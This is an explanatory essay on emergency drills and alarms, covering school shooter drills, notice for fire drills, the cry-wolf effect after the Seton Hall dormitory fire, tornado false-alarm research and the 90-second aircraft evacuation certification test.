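The clearest evidence of distress comes from American schools, which rehearse for gun attacks as well as fires. In December 2018, Lake Brantley High School in Florida held a drill without warning its students. Staff received a message that there was an active shooter, and students sent their parents what they thought might be their last messages.

*Impacts of school shooter drills on the psychological well-being of American K-12 school communities* (ElSherief, Saha and colleagues, 2021) compared social media posts connected with 114 schools in the 90 days before and after a drill. Signs of stress and anxiety in the posts rose by 42%, and signs of depression by 39%. These figures are evidence that shooter drills can upset people for weeks, although they are based on language rather than diagnoses. Because they do not separate unannounced drills from announced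 ones, they cannot show how much of the harm comes from surprise.

Calmer drills appear to do less harm. In *Effects of an Intruder Crisis Drill on Children's Knowledge, Anxiety, and Perceptions of School Safety* (2007), Zhe and Nickerson randomly assigned 74 children to an intruder drill or a control group. The children in the drill learned more about what to do and were no more anxious afterwards. With so few children, the study could have missed a small rise in anxiety, but it shows that children can learn from a drill without a simulated attack.

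*School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, advises schools to announce active shooter drills, and not to simulate attacks or deceive people into believing that one is under way. Some states already regulated such drills. A 2021 Texas law requires schools to give notice of exercises that simulate an attack, and New York's 2024 rules forbid props and actors that imitate a shooting and require schools to tell parents about drills beforehand.

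This evidence applies only partly to fire drills. An unexpected fire bell leaves people unsure whether the danger is real, and most will have heard many harmless ones, whereas a false message that a gunman is in the building is terrifying. An office fire drill would come closer to the school drills if its organizers filled a corridor with artificial smoke and told staff that colleagues were trapped. In both kinds of drill, organizers can test whether people recognize an alarm by leaving the date unannounced, without lying about the danger.

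### The case for giving notice

Announcing a drill has clear advantages for training. Wardens can rehearse the parts of the job they find hardest, and trainers can stop to correct mistakes. People with disabilities can take part with the right helpers and equipment, as they did in the Finnish church. Organizers often leave them out of unannounced drills for their own safety.

Announced drills are also better for finding physical faults, because organizers can post observers at every door and repeat a step that goes wrong. It therefore makes sense to start with an announced drill, fix the faults it reveals, and then hold an unannounced one to see how people respond without advance notice. Starting with an unannounced drill may frighten or endanger people to reveal a fault, such as a locked exit, that an announced drill could have revealed.

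A semi-announced drill might seem a good compromise, but much depends on how precise the notice is. Suppose that an organization will hold one drill at a random moment within some period, and that the alarm sounds the same whether it is a drill or not. Of all the alarms in that period, the share that are drills is roughly:

share = 1 / (1 + number of unplanned alarms expected in the period)

In the Canadian office records, there were about four drills for every unplanned evacuation. At that ratio, a building with one drill a year would average one unplanned alarm every four years. If the manager announces the week of the drill, an employee who hears an alarm that week can be more than 99% sure that it is the drill. Announcing only the month lowers that to 98%. Either way, employees have little reason to wonder whether there is a fire.

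If the manager says only that there will be a drill at some point in the year, the chance that an alarm is a drill falls to 80%. This is the same as with no notice, because four in five alarms in such a building are drills. Such notice would give people time to raise medical concerns, arrange help or agree to be filmed, while barely reducing the realism of the test.

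## Repeated alarms, the Seton Hall fire and the cry-wolf effect

At about 4:30 on the morning of 19 January 2000, fire broke out in Boland Hall, a six-storey dormitory at Seton Hall University in New Jersey. The alarm sounded, and many of the 640 residents went back to sleep. The building had had 18 false alarms since September, according to the Associated Press report *Three killed, 62 hurt in Seton Hall fire* (2000). Seven of them came in the week of the end-of-term exams. Many were pranks, and some students had begun to ignore the alarm, as the student newspaper The Setonian later recalled. That night many assumed the alarm was another prank, The Seattle Times reported in *3 die in Seton Hall dorm fire* (2000).

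Screams and the smell of smoke soon changed their minds. One student on the third floor, where the fire had started in a lounge, opened the door and saw ceiling tiles falling. The student put a wet towel under the door, kicked out the window screens and got mattresses ready in case it was necessary to jump. At least two other students jumped, and firefighters brought some down by ladder. Three students died. The Associated Press counted 62 injured at the time, while Seton Hall University's *Remembering the 25th Anniversary of the Boland Hall Fire* (2025) gives 58.

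The false alarms clearly delayed many of the survivors, but it is less clear that they caused the deaths. Rescuers found two of the dead in the lounge and the third in a nearby bedroom, and the news reports do not establish whether any of them had ignored the alarm. The dormitory also had no sprinklers.

A similar fire had injured 34 people in 1979 at Thurston Hall, a dormitory at George Washington University. There had been 17 false alarms there since the previous July, and students again told reporters they had assumed the alarm was another false one, according to The GW Hatchet's *Seton Hall U. fire disaster remnant of Thurston's 1979 close call* (2000). Both fires started at about four in the morning, when students might have been slow to get up even if there had been no earlier false alarms. Without a building that had no false alarms for comparison, nobody can say how much the earlier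 alarms slowed the students' response.

These were false alarms, not drills. They count against frequent drills only if people learn the same lesson from both.

### Habituation, the cry-wolf effect and drill fatigue

People often use the word "complacency" for anyone who stays put when an alarm rings, but it covers different problems.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. It doesn't require an opinion about the signal. Someone who lives beside a railway stops noticing the trains without deciding that they are harmless. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of belief in warnings after earlier ones proved false. The person notices the alarm but thinks it is wrong. Drill fatigue is declining effort and attention in drills because people find them frequent, costly or pointless. An office worker who dawdles on the stairs in every drill may still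 hurry out when an alarm seems genuine.

| | What weakens | What should help | What should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Reaction to the sound | A different sound, or a long gap between alarms | Explaining why the last alarm was false |
| Cry-wolf effect | Belief in the warning | Fewer false alarms, or confirmation from somebody trusted | A new bell on the same faulty detectors |
| Drill fatigue | Willingness to take part | Fewer, shorter or more useful drills | Repairing the detectors |

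A drill that everyone knows is a drill could add to habituation and fatigue, but it shouldn't produce a cry-wolf effect, because nobody has claimed there is a fire.

The residents of Boland Hall woke up, considered the alarm and judged it to be a prank, which fits the cry-wolf effect better than habituation. An interview in the magazine Nautilus shows the difference more clearly. In Carnation, an American town where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident finds even the weekly test so distressing that she leaves town for it. She said that another alarm would probably fill her with panic, but that she would wait to find out whether it was real. She trusted the siren less even though her fear of it had not weakened, so changing its sound would not help her.

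### How often an alarm means fire

Some disbelief is reasonable, because fires are rare. Imagine a building with two unannounced drills and six false alarms a year, and one fire every 50 years, or 0.02 a year. All these numbers are invented. If the alarm sounds the same every time, the chance that a given alarm means fire is:

chance of fire = fires / (fires + false alarms + drills) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 6 + 2) = 0.25%

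That is about one alarm in 400. If the manager holds twelve drills a year instead of two, the chance falls to 0.02/18.02, or 0.11%, about one in 900.

Now suppose that a loudspeaker message declares each drill to be a drill while it is happening. An alarm without that message must then be either a false alarm or a fire, and the chance of fire is 0.02/6.02, or 0.33%, however many drills the manager holds. Reducing the false alarms makes a much bigger difference once the drills are declared:

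| Drills a year | False alarms a year | Chance of fire, drills not declared | Chance of fire, drills declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 12 | 6 | 0.11% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.66% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.15% | 2.0% |

The message that an alarm is a drill has to come with the alarm, because people who learn this only at the assembly point can't tell the drill from a fire when they hear the bell. A declared drill, like an announced one, can't test whether people recognize an alarm, and somebody must be ready to cancel the message if a real fire starts. But a manager doesn't have to declare every drill. With ten declared drills a year for practice and two undeclared ones as tests, 0.25% of undeclared alarms are real fires, the same as if there were only two drills a year.

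Leaving is sensible even when the chance that an alarm signals a real fire is only 0.11%. Suppose that leaving takes five minutes and that staying would raise a person's risk of death in a real fire by one percentage point. People who always leave would together spend about 140 days evacuating for each death avoided if there were two drills, and about 310 days if there were twelve. Both are short compared with the 60 years a student has left to live.

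People don't necessarily reason this way. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that volunteers in Bliss's laboratory experiments responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they thought a real problem was. If people in the imaginary building matched the odds exactly, they would ignore 399 alarms out of 400. Real office workers leave far more often, perhaps because a warden is watching or because everyone else is going, but neither reason applies to a student alone in a bedroom at 4:30.

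A second cue can outweigh hundreds of false alarms. If people smell smoke in half of all fires but in only one in a thousand of the other alarms, the smell multiplies the odds of fire by 500. With two drills a year, it raises the chance that an alarm is a real fire from 0.25% to 56%, and with twelve, from 0.11% to 36%. The extra drills still lower the chance, but the smoke changes it far more. This is roughly what happened in Boland Hall, where people who had dismissed the bell left when they smelled smoke, by which time the fire had had longer to grow.

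### Experiments with electric shocks

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory for the book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Breznitz was interested in how they affect people's fear and what people do to protect themselves, which need not change together. The chapter *It's Now or Never* describes a design in which volunteers received three successive warnings, A, B and C, before an electric shock. They had three minutes to protect themselves and could do so at any moment before the shock.

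Most people who protected themselves did so as soon as warning A began. Breznitz thought this timing might explain how fear and protective behaviour are related. Fear that builds during B and C, for instance, comes too late to influence a decision made at A. Breznitz therefore planned another experiment in which the instructions controlled when people had to decide.

If people treat fire alarms in the same way, disbelief does the most harm in the first seconds, when people who are going to act normally do so. But the volunteers knew the warnings were about a shock and had nothing else to do, whereas someone hearing a fire bell has to work out what it refers to and may be asleep or busy. The second cue at Boland Hall also got many people to leave who had ignored the first, so people who initially decide to stay may still leave later.

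### False alarms and tornadoes

The largest studies of the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory concern American tornado warnings. About three-quarters of these warnings are false alarms, in which no tornado appears in the warned area during the warning period. The proportion varies by area, so researchers can compare places with higher and lower false-alarm rates.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after controlling for tornado strength and other factors. The finding is important because the data cover deaths and injuries, but they do not show what people did when they heard the warnings.

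For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households after 17 weather events, within about a month of each. People in areas with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, and in particular less likely to have sheltered. The logistic coefficient was −0.020 for each percentage point of the ratio (p = 0.003). This implies that if 60% of people would act where half of all warnings are false, about 48% would act where three-quarters are false.

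Lim and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect. They ran four online surveys in the south-eastern United States in 2016, with 4,162 respondents in all. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether the person had acted on a tornado warning.

A study may find no significant effect because it was too imprecise to detect one. To allow for a check on this, the table shows all the results on the same scale, as the change in the odds of acting where the false alarm ratio is 20 percentage points higher. The intervals are inferred from the published p-values.

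| Data | Odds of acting, relative to the area with fewer false alarms | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues, telephone interviews | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.87 |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | 1.12 | 0.94 to 1.33 |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | 1.06 | 0.88 to 1.28 |

The intervals don't overlap, so the studies disagree by more than the usual sampling error. But the interval for the telephone interviews is probably too narrow. Each of the 17 events had one area, so there were only about 17 different false alarm ratios to compare, and any other difference between those areas could have produced the result. One area had a violent tornado, for example, and another had none. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

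Lim and colleagues could say little from their online surveys about what happens when most warnings are right, because the counties surveyed averaged a false alarm ratio of about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. They also asked respondents about a past tornado, which some may have remembered poorly.

Both groups found that people have little idea how many warnings are false. In the online surveys, people put the figure at 39% on average, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual ratio. In the telephone interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10. These ratings did not predict whether they acted, while in the online surveys people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. These results don't fit well with the cry-wolf explanation, in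 which false alarms affect behavior by changing what people believe. If the effect in the telephone interviews is real, habituation would explain it more easily, since people can get used to alarms without keeping count of the false ones.

False alarms can damage trust in warnings more directly in a building than across a county. A homeowner whose house is missed by a tornado by ten kilometres may not know whether the warning was wrong, and Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody tells the public when a warning turns out to be false. Students who have evacuated a dormitory for a false alarm know there was no fire. The residents of Boland Hall had been through 18 alarms without a fire, so the reassuring results from the online surveys may not apply to them.

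### Complacent workers and practised hotel staff

Evidence from workplaces addresses the subject more directly, but the study design is weaker. For *Occupant complacency in workplace fire evacuations*, Gold, Thomas and colleagues (2024) sent safety professionals around the world an eight-question survey on how to define complacency, how common it is and what to do about it. Respondents emphasized management involvement, training, communication, drills and fire wardens. Their experience makes their opinions useful, but nobody in the study observed an evacuation, so the survey can't show that any of these measures gets workers out sooner.

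Calling the problem complacency may also lead managers to the wrong remedy. A worker who has evacuated for six false alarms in a year and ignores the seventh is acting on accurate information about the building. Repairing the detector would make the alarms more reliable, which a poster about taking them seriously would not do.

In the unannounced Malaysian hotel drill, staff who had been through more drills estimated that they started leaving sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if frequent drills mainly bred indifference. Noumeur and colleagues asked each of them, as they came out of the building, how long they had taken to start leaving, and 80 gave complete answers. About 85% had taken part in at least one drill before.

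Noumeur and colleagues found that each step up in staff's earlier drill participation multiplied their odds of taking one to three minutes to leave, rather than a minute or less, by 0.27 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.69). If one employee had an even chance of leaving within a minute rather than in one to three, a colleague one step higher would have a 79% chance. The estimated odds of taking three to five minutes, or more than five, also fell with participation, but these estimates were compatible with no effect.

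This is encouraging but not strong evidence. The analysis produced 15 coefficients, for five characteristics in each of three time bands, so one or two might look significant by chance. Multiplying the p-value of 0.006 by 15, a common but strict correction for multiple tests, gives 0.09. Noumeur and colleagues also conclude that awareness of the evacuation procedure shortened delays, but their coefficient has the opposite sign, which would mean that staff who knew the procedure were much more likely to take one to three minutes to leave than to leave within one. They may have coded "aware" as the lower number, which would reverse the meaning. Until that is clear, the claim that awareness helps is unreliable.

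The hotel also held few drills. Malaysian rules call for at least one a year and preferably two, so even the most practised staff had probably taken part in only a handful over several years. Their results are evidence that a few drills do no harm, but they don't show what effect monthly drills would have.

### How many drills to hold

Legal requirements vary too widely to show how many drills are best, and Gwynne and colleagues found very little research on the question in their 2017 review. Gold and colleagues cite a study by Miguel and colleagues in which workers behaved better as they went through more drills. But Miguel and colleagues called for more research on whether better behaviour shortens an evacuation.

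The best drill frequency probably differs by skill. People may remember the way to the exit for years, while a warden who has used an evacuation chair once may forget how within months. Monthly one-hour drills for 1,000 employees would take 12,000 hours a year, and staff might learn more overall if most of that time went to training the wardens.

An organization with many similar buildings could measure some of this. It could randomly assign 40 buildings to hold one, two, four or twelve drills a year. After two years, it could compare how quickly people left in false alarms and check whether those in the buildings with twelve drills had become slower to believe the alarm. Drill times would be a less clear measure, because people tired of drills may walk slowly in a drill but quickly in an unexpected alarm. To separate belief from habituation, the organization could tell people during each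 drill that it was a drill in half of the buildings in each group.

### Making alarms believable

The most direct remedy for the cry-wolf effect is to have fewer false alarms. The alarm in Boland Hall went off six times in 2014, according to The Setonian, compared with 18 false alarms in less than five months before the fire. The university now holds two planned drills in each hall every semester and treats every alarm as real. New Jersey also required its colleges to install fire suppression systems in all student residences, which protect people even if they stay in bed.

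A detector made less sensitive so that it ignores burnt toast may also take longer to respond to a smouldering mattress. Ripberger and colleagues, whose work both tornado studies cite, found that missed tornadoes as well as false alarms lowered trust in the US National Weather Service. Moving the detector away from the kitchen, or catching the pranksters, reduces false alarms without making the detector less sensitive.

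#### Telling people what is happening

A spoken message can supply some of the information that a bell leaves out. *To Prevent "Panic" in an Underground Emergency* (1991), by Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime, compares five evacuations of an underground railway station in Newcastle, England, in which passengers received different information. When there was only a bell, most people kept waiting for trains or standing about, and the station had still not emptied after almost 15 minutes. When announcements told passengers what the problem was and where to go, everyone was out in about six minutes. Staff who gave instructions in person also got people moving.

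Each form of warning had only one trial, so the exact times would vary in repeat trials. But the difference between the bell and the full announcements is large, and it makes sense because passengers who heard the bell could not tell what it was for. The station tests are weaker evidence about people who understand an alarm but no longer believe it.

The students in Boland Hall would have learned nothing new from a recorded message that plays whenever a detector goes off, because they would have heard it during all 18 false alarms. They would have learned more from a live announcement by someone who had seen smoke on the third floor, because nobody makes that announcement when there is no smoke. The same reasoning applies to the phrase "this is not a drill", which the security guard shouted in the Louisiana library fire. During a drill at the Malaysian hotel, a recorded voice told staff that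 it was not a drill. This probably made the test more realistic, but the staff now have a reason to doubt those words in a fire.

#### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to explain openly why a false alarm happened, so that people remain willing to trust the message and whoever issued it. The tornado interviews support this advice only indirectly. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. Some of the second group spoke of being lied to. A good explanation might move people from the second view to the first. But the view people held did not predict whether they took protective action, so changing it may not make them more likely to take shelter.

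People seem less resentful of false alarms than officials fear. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, relief and gratitude rose when a tornado failed to appear, while anger did not change. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, though 38% said they would second-guess later warnings. These answers are predictions of their own behaviour, and such predictions can be badly wrong, as the Portuguese survey of people's reasons for leaving a building showed.

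Some correct warnings look false. A storm off New Zealand produced a wave of about 10 metres, but whether such a storm floods a particular street depends on the tide and the shape of the coast, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026). People on a dry street may conclude that the forecasters were wrong. Similarly, if a resident puts out a burning pan before the neighbours reach the car park, the neighbours may count a correct alarm as a false one. A note on the door the next morning would easily correct that, and residents would know that at least one of their alarms had been for a real fire.

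Telling students that the latest alarm was another prank is honest, but it can also backfire by confirming their reason for staying in bed. It would be more useful to add that the university has found the culprit or put covers on the alarm buttons, since students would then have reason to think the next alarm is less likely to be a prank.

#### Varying and discussing drills

Varying the scenarios should help mainly with drill fatigue. Experienced employees learn almost nothing from a sixth walk down the same stairs, but if that staircase is closed, they have to find another. Variation may also limit habituation if people stop associating the alarm with a single routine. It does little to make people believe the alarm, because they still hear it when there is no fire.

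Debriefing gives people a reason for the interruption. At the Malaysian hotel, staff completed the questionnaire and then attended a session on fire safety and why evacuation matters, so the organizers could discuss what people had just done rather than the instructions in a manual. To find out whether the session worked, the hotel would have to hold another unannounced drill and compare the staff who attended with those who were off duty that day.

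## The 90-second aircraft evacuation test

The US Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers of airliners with 44 or more passenger seats to show that a full cabin of passengers and crew can reach the ground within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. A manufacturer that fails the drill may have to change the cabin or sell the aircraft with fewer seats, whereas a hotel whose staff respond slowly in a drill can train them and try again. Because the volunteers are there only to help assess the aircraft, the evacuation test largely avoids the conflict between training and assessment.

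### The conditions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced evacuation tests for airlines in 1965, with a limit of 120 seconds. Two years later it extended them to manufacturers and cut the limit to 90 seconds, mainly because inflatable slides had improved, according to the FAA's *Revision of Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures To Improve Participant Safety* (1995). The limit therefore isn't based on a calculation of how long people could survive a fire in the aircraft being tested. *Appendix J to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the current test conditions.

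| | In the test | In an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Exits | One from each pair, which the manufacturer proposes and the FAA approves | Whichever exits fire, water and damage leave usable |
| Light | Near darkness outside, emergency lighting inside | Day or night, sometimes with smoke |
| Passengers | Adults in normal health, at least 40% women and 35% over 50, with three dolls as infants | Also children, disabled people and families |
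| Luggage | Bags, blankets and pillows scattered in the aisles | Passengers also stop to fetch their own bags |
| Aircraft | Level, on its wheels | Sometimes tilted, broken or in water |

The test is an announced drill, but participants aren't told which exits will open. They can't rehearse, and anyone who took part in a similar test in the previous six months is excluded. They may hear the usual safety briefing before take-off. The test can measure how well people find a usable exit, but nobody has to work out whether there is an emergency or look for a child seated in another row, and nobody is afraid of burning.

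### Passing, failing and calculating

Airbus tested its double-deck A380 in a dark hangar in Hamburg in March 2006. All 873 people on board, including 20 crew, got out in 78 seconds through 8 of the 16 exits. One volunteer broke a leg, and about thirty others had minor injuries. The result let Airbus offer the aircraft with up to 853 passenger seats, though airlines fitted far fewer. The test was a single run, so it doesn't show how often the same cabin would empty within 90 seconds.

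The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 failed the test twice on 26 October 1991, when its manufacturer wanted approval for more seats, and one participant was seriously injured. In 19 tests between 1972 and 1991, the FAA counted 269 injuries among 5,797 people, or about one for every 22 people, and the worst was a case of paralysis.

The FAA has since made the tests safer by letting manufacturers inflate the slides beforehand, provided they account for the time it would take to prepare each exit. This prevents people from jumping before a slide is ready, but an aircraft can now pass without anyone in the cabin having to deal with a slide that fails to inflate.

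Manufacturers can sometimes replace the full test with an analysis based on earlier tests and trials of individual components. Boeing certified its 787 this way, as Senators Duckworth and Baldwin (2026) complained in a letter to the FAA. The basic calculation adds up how many people each exit can handle:

people out in 90 seconds = sum over exits of flow rate × (90 − time to prepare the exit)

In an invented example, each of four exits takes 15 seconds to prepare and then passes 1.2 people a second. Each exit can clear 90 people in 90 seconds, so the aircraft could carry 360, including crew. But if these figures were only averages, and each exit had an even chance of clearing its 90 people in time, independently of the others, all four would succeed in only one evacuation in 16. Crew can improve those odds by sending people to a faster exit. Even so, an aircraft needs an average evacuation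 time somewhat below 90 seconds to pass reliably.

### When the clock starts and stops

The times people quote for tests and accidents often measure different things.

| Event | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification test | Signal to begin, with everyone belted in | Last person reaches the ground, or a ramp off the wing | Limit of 90 seconds |
| Airline's test of its cabin crew, without passengers | Signal to begin | Crew have opened their exits and inflated the slides | Limit of 15 seconds |
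| Japan Airlines flight 516 | Landing | Last person leaves the aircraft | About 18 minutes |

Flight 516, an Airbus A350, hit a coast guard aircraft as it landed at Tokyo's Haneda airport on 2 January 2024 and caught fire. All 379 people on board escaped, while five of the six in the other aircraft died. Japan Airlines said soon afterwards that the escape took 18 minutes, including the time the aircraft took to stop, the crew's search for safe exits and the final check of the cabin. The announcement system had failed, and the crew could use only three of the eight exits. The test leaves out most of the steps that took extra time, so the 18 minutes do not mean that the passengers moved twelve times as slowly as test volunteers.

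In August 2016, an Emirates Boeing 777 with 300 people on board crashed on the runway in Dubai and burned. Investigators found that all but two got down the slides in about 6 minutes 40 seconds. That time comes closer to measuring the evacuation alone, but is still more than four times the 90-second limit. Wind blew some of the slides about, and many passengers took their bags.

### What passengers did in 46 evacuations

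The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, examined ordinary evacuations as well as disasters. Its *Emergency Evacuation of Commercial Airplanes* (2000) covers 46 evacuations between September 1997 and June 1999, involving 2,651 passengers. The NTSB studied 30 of them in detail, and 457 passengers returned questionnaires.

Most people behaved much as volunteers do. Three-quarters of those who answered agreed that passengers had cooperated, and 13% disagreed. In the worst accident, at Little Rock, Arkansas, where 11 people died, only 6% disagreed, so danger did not necessarily make people selfish. About 12% of all respondents had climbed over seats, but four-fifths of these were at Little Rock, where broken seats blocked the aisles and climbing was probably the only way out for some of them.

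Luggage was a bigger departure from the test. Of the 419 respondents who had brought bags into the cabin, 208 tried to take one with them, most often for money, a wallet or credit cards. Flight attendants named bags as an obstruction more often than anything else, and some argued with passengers about them or threw bags out of the way. The certification test scatters bags on the floor beforehand, which reproduces the clutter but not the passengers reaching into overhead lockers while others wait behind them.

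Passengers also had trouble with the exits over the wings. They usually have to open these themselves, and the hatch can weigh nearly 30 kilograms. In three of the four evacuations where the NTSB had details of passengers opening an overwing exit, somebody had difficulty. Of 42 respondents in exit rows, 22 had not read the safety card.

Most of these events were mild. About 92% of the people on board were uninjured, and eight of the evacuations followed false warnings of fire in the hold. The study provides good evidence about ordinary evacuations but little about cabins filling with smoke. In a runway collision at Los Angeles in 1991, ten people died of smoke inhalation while queuing for one overwing exit. Passengers had been slow to open it, and two had scuffled.

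### The Cranfield experiments

In 1985 a Boeing 737 caught fire during take-off at Manchester, England, and 55 people died even though the aircraft had stopped on the ground. Survivors described people getting stuck at the partition near the front and in the row beside the overwing exit. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority asked researchers at Cranfield, led by the psychologist Helen Muir, why these problems appeared in accidents when certification tests had not shown them.

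*Aircraft evacuations* (Muir, Marrison and Evans, 1989) describes evacuations of a Trident airliner parked on the Cranfield airfield. Volunteers took part in groups of about 60. Researchers dressed as cabin crew gave a safety briefing, and loudspeakers played the sounds of an aircraft taxiing and abandoning its take-off. After either 7 or 25 seconds of silence, the volunteers heard the order to undo their seat belts and get out.

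All the volunteers received £10 for attending. In the competitive series, 1,558 people each took part in four evacuations, and the first half of the group to get out each time immediately received another £5 each in cash. In the cooperative series, another 704 people each took part in two evacuations and were simply told to get out as quickly as possible.

The researchers varied the width of the passage that led through the partition to two open doors, and the gap between the rows of seats beside the overwing exit. They measured the time from the order to leave until the thirtieth person got out, because people who saw that they had missed the bonus tended to stop competing.

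| Cabin layout | Competitive (seconds) | Cooperative (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage through the partition** | | |
| 51 cm | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| 61 cm | 24.5 | 21.8 |
| 69 cm | 23.2 | 23.7 |
| 76 cm | 18.4 | 23.4 |
| 91 cm | 17.2 | 21.4 |
| One side of the partition removed | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| **Gap beside the overwing exit** | | |
| 8 cm | 71.4 | 53.2 |
| 15 cm, with the seat next to the exit removed | 53.2 | 39.6 |
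| 33 cm | 55.9 | 39.9 |
| 46 cm | 53.7 | 37.2 |
| 64 cm | 54.9 | 40.8 |
| 86 cm | 62.3 | 35.3 |

People competing for money got out faster than people who were cooperating when the passage was wide. When it was narrow, they jammed against each other and lost much of the benefit of their effort. At the overwing exit, where people had to climb through a small hatch one at a time, competition slowed evacuation by 14 to 27 seconds in every layout.

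Muir and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two series at the partition. This is consistent with the pattern in the table, because the delays in narrow passages cancel the gains in wide ones when averaged over all six widths. But the evidence for each width is limited, because the cooperative series had only two evacuations per layout.

#### Blockages and bonuses

The safety officer had to halt five competitive evacuations because people had blocked the overwing exit, and two more because somebody had fallen at the partition. None of the 24 cooperative evacuations had to be halted. But three of the seven halts came in an older seating layout that wasn't used in the cooperative series. If halts were equally likely in both series in the layouts they shared, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing none in the 24 cooperative evacuations. The films are better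 evidence of a difference, because they show people repeatedly getting stuck in the narrow layouts during competitive evacuations, but not during cooperative ones.

Muir and colleagues rotated the seats so that, in an orderly evacuation, everybody would win two of the four bonuses. Only 37% did, while 9% won all four and 12% won none. They took this as a sign that people differ in how well they cope, but luck could account for most of the spread. If each bonus had depended on a coin toss, 37.5% would have won exactly two, 6% all four and 6% none. The share who won none was about twice that, which suggests that a minority really were at a disadvantage. Men also did better than women.

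#### What five pounds can reproduce

A £5 bonus made people compete with their neighbours enough to show how a narrow gap jams. Survivors of an aircraft fire who watched the films said their own evacuation had begun like the cooperative trials and became more like the competitive ones once conditions were life-threatening.

However, the bonus makes people compete at different times than a fire would. In the experiment, people competed from the first second, and those at the back gave up once they had lost their chance of a bonus. In a fire, the people at the back may have the strongest reason to push, because the smoke reaches them while they are still waiting. Paying individuals also can't show what parents do when their children are slow. The volunteers were all fit and aged 20 to 50, had no bags to fetch, and left by ramps instead of slides. Muir and colleagues expected real evacuations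 to take considerably longer.

Stronger incentives would create other problems. The volunteers called the rush frightening, and with the partition partly removed, the crowd sometimes pushed the crew member at the door out of the aircraft. *Aircraft evacuations* (Muir, Bottomley and Hall, 1992) describes later competitive evacuations that Cranfield ran in non-toxic smoke, which reduced visibility without poisoning the volunteers.

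*Aircraft Evacuations Onto Escape Slides and Platforms I*, by FAA researchers McLean, George and colleagues (1996), also compared competing and cooperating groups, using both slides and platforms level with the door. According to a Flight Safety Foundation summary (1996), offering money strongly affected speed, and people generally left faster onto platforms than onto slides. The researchers warned that such results are very sensitive to how the experiment is run. In an earlier FAA study of overwing exits, for example, each participant went through the exit 30 times, and the NTSB objected that such practised people might not behave like a passenger using the exit for the first time.

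### A benchmark and a forecast

The FAA defends the 90-second test by saying that it was never meant to predict what happens in a crash. In a 1995 notice, the agency described it as a test of capability "under a consistent set of prescribed conditions" and said it was not meant to show that everyone could escape from every conceivable emergency. The test is therefore a benchmark, and unlike a forecast, it can be useful without getting the evacuation time roughly right, provided that designs that do better in the test also do better in accidents.

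This defence is reasonable, because if one manufacturer tested with smoke and elderly passengers and another without, nobody could compare their aircraft. The NTSB also credits the tests with exposing inadequate slides, which manufacturers then corrected, and with leading to changes in the number and position of cabin crew.

But a ranking of layouts tested under equal conditions may not hold when those conditions change. At Cranfield, the widest gap beside the overwing exit gave the fastest time when people cooperated but the second slowest when they competed, because it let more people reach the hatch at once than could climb through it. A regulator who saw only the cooperative trials might have recommended removing a whole row of seats. Those trials could still have identified the worst layout, since the narrowest gap came last in both series. With only two cooperative evacuations per layout,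 the order of the better ones is uncertain, but there is a clear risk that the best design depends on how people behave.

We can't tell from accident statistics how good a benchmark the test is. The NTSB counted 568 accidents involving US airlines between 1983 and 2000, in which 51,207 of just over 53,000 people on board survived, but many of those accidents posed little threat to life. Claims Journal's *Airlines Dodge Minimum Seat Sizes as FAA Finds No Safety Issue* (2018) reports that evacuations have become much safer, and attributes this to better exits and lighting, stronger seats and less flammable materials. The test may have contributed to some of those improvements, but nobody can say how much.

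### Designing for the test

The test also gives manufacturers a target. The number of passengers in a successful test sets the maximum number of seats for that type of aircraft, so if a design empties in 75 seconds, the manufacturer can add seats and still meet the 90-second limit. Manufacturers know the test conditions years in advance and have a commercial reason to spend money on what the test measures.

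The evacuation test can improve safety. When Boeing wanted to put more passengers in its newer 737s, European regulators insisted on a significant change to the cabin, so Boeing developed a hinged overwing hatch that swings outwards and up. Passengers no longer have to pull a heavy hatch inwards and find somewhere to put it, which helps in a real fire as well as in a test.

The incentive is weaker for anything outside the test conditions. The invented aircraft, with 360 people and four usable exits, empties in exactly 90 seconds. If fire blocks one more exit, 120 people have to leave through each of the other three. That takes 100 seconds after the 15 seconds of preparation, so the evacuation takes 115 seconds even if everyone behaves perfectly. Flight 516 had only three usable exits out of eight. After a US Airways aircraft landed on the Hudson River in January 2009, water made the rear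 exits unusable. *Human behaviour in emergency situations* (Stedmon, Lawson and colleagues, 2015) describes how passengers crowded at the overwing exits until the crew called some of them forward.

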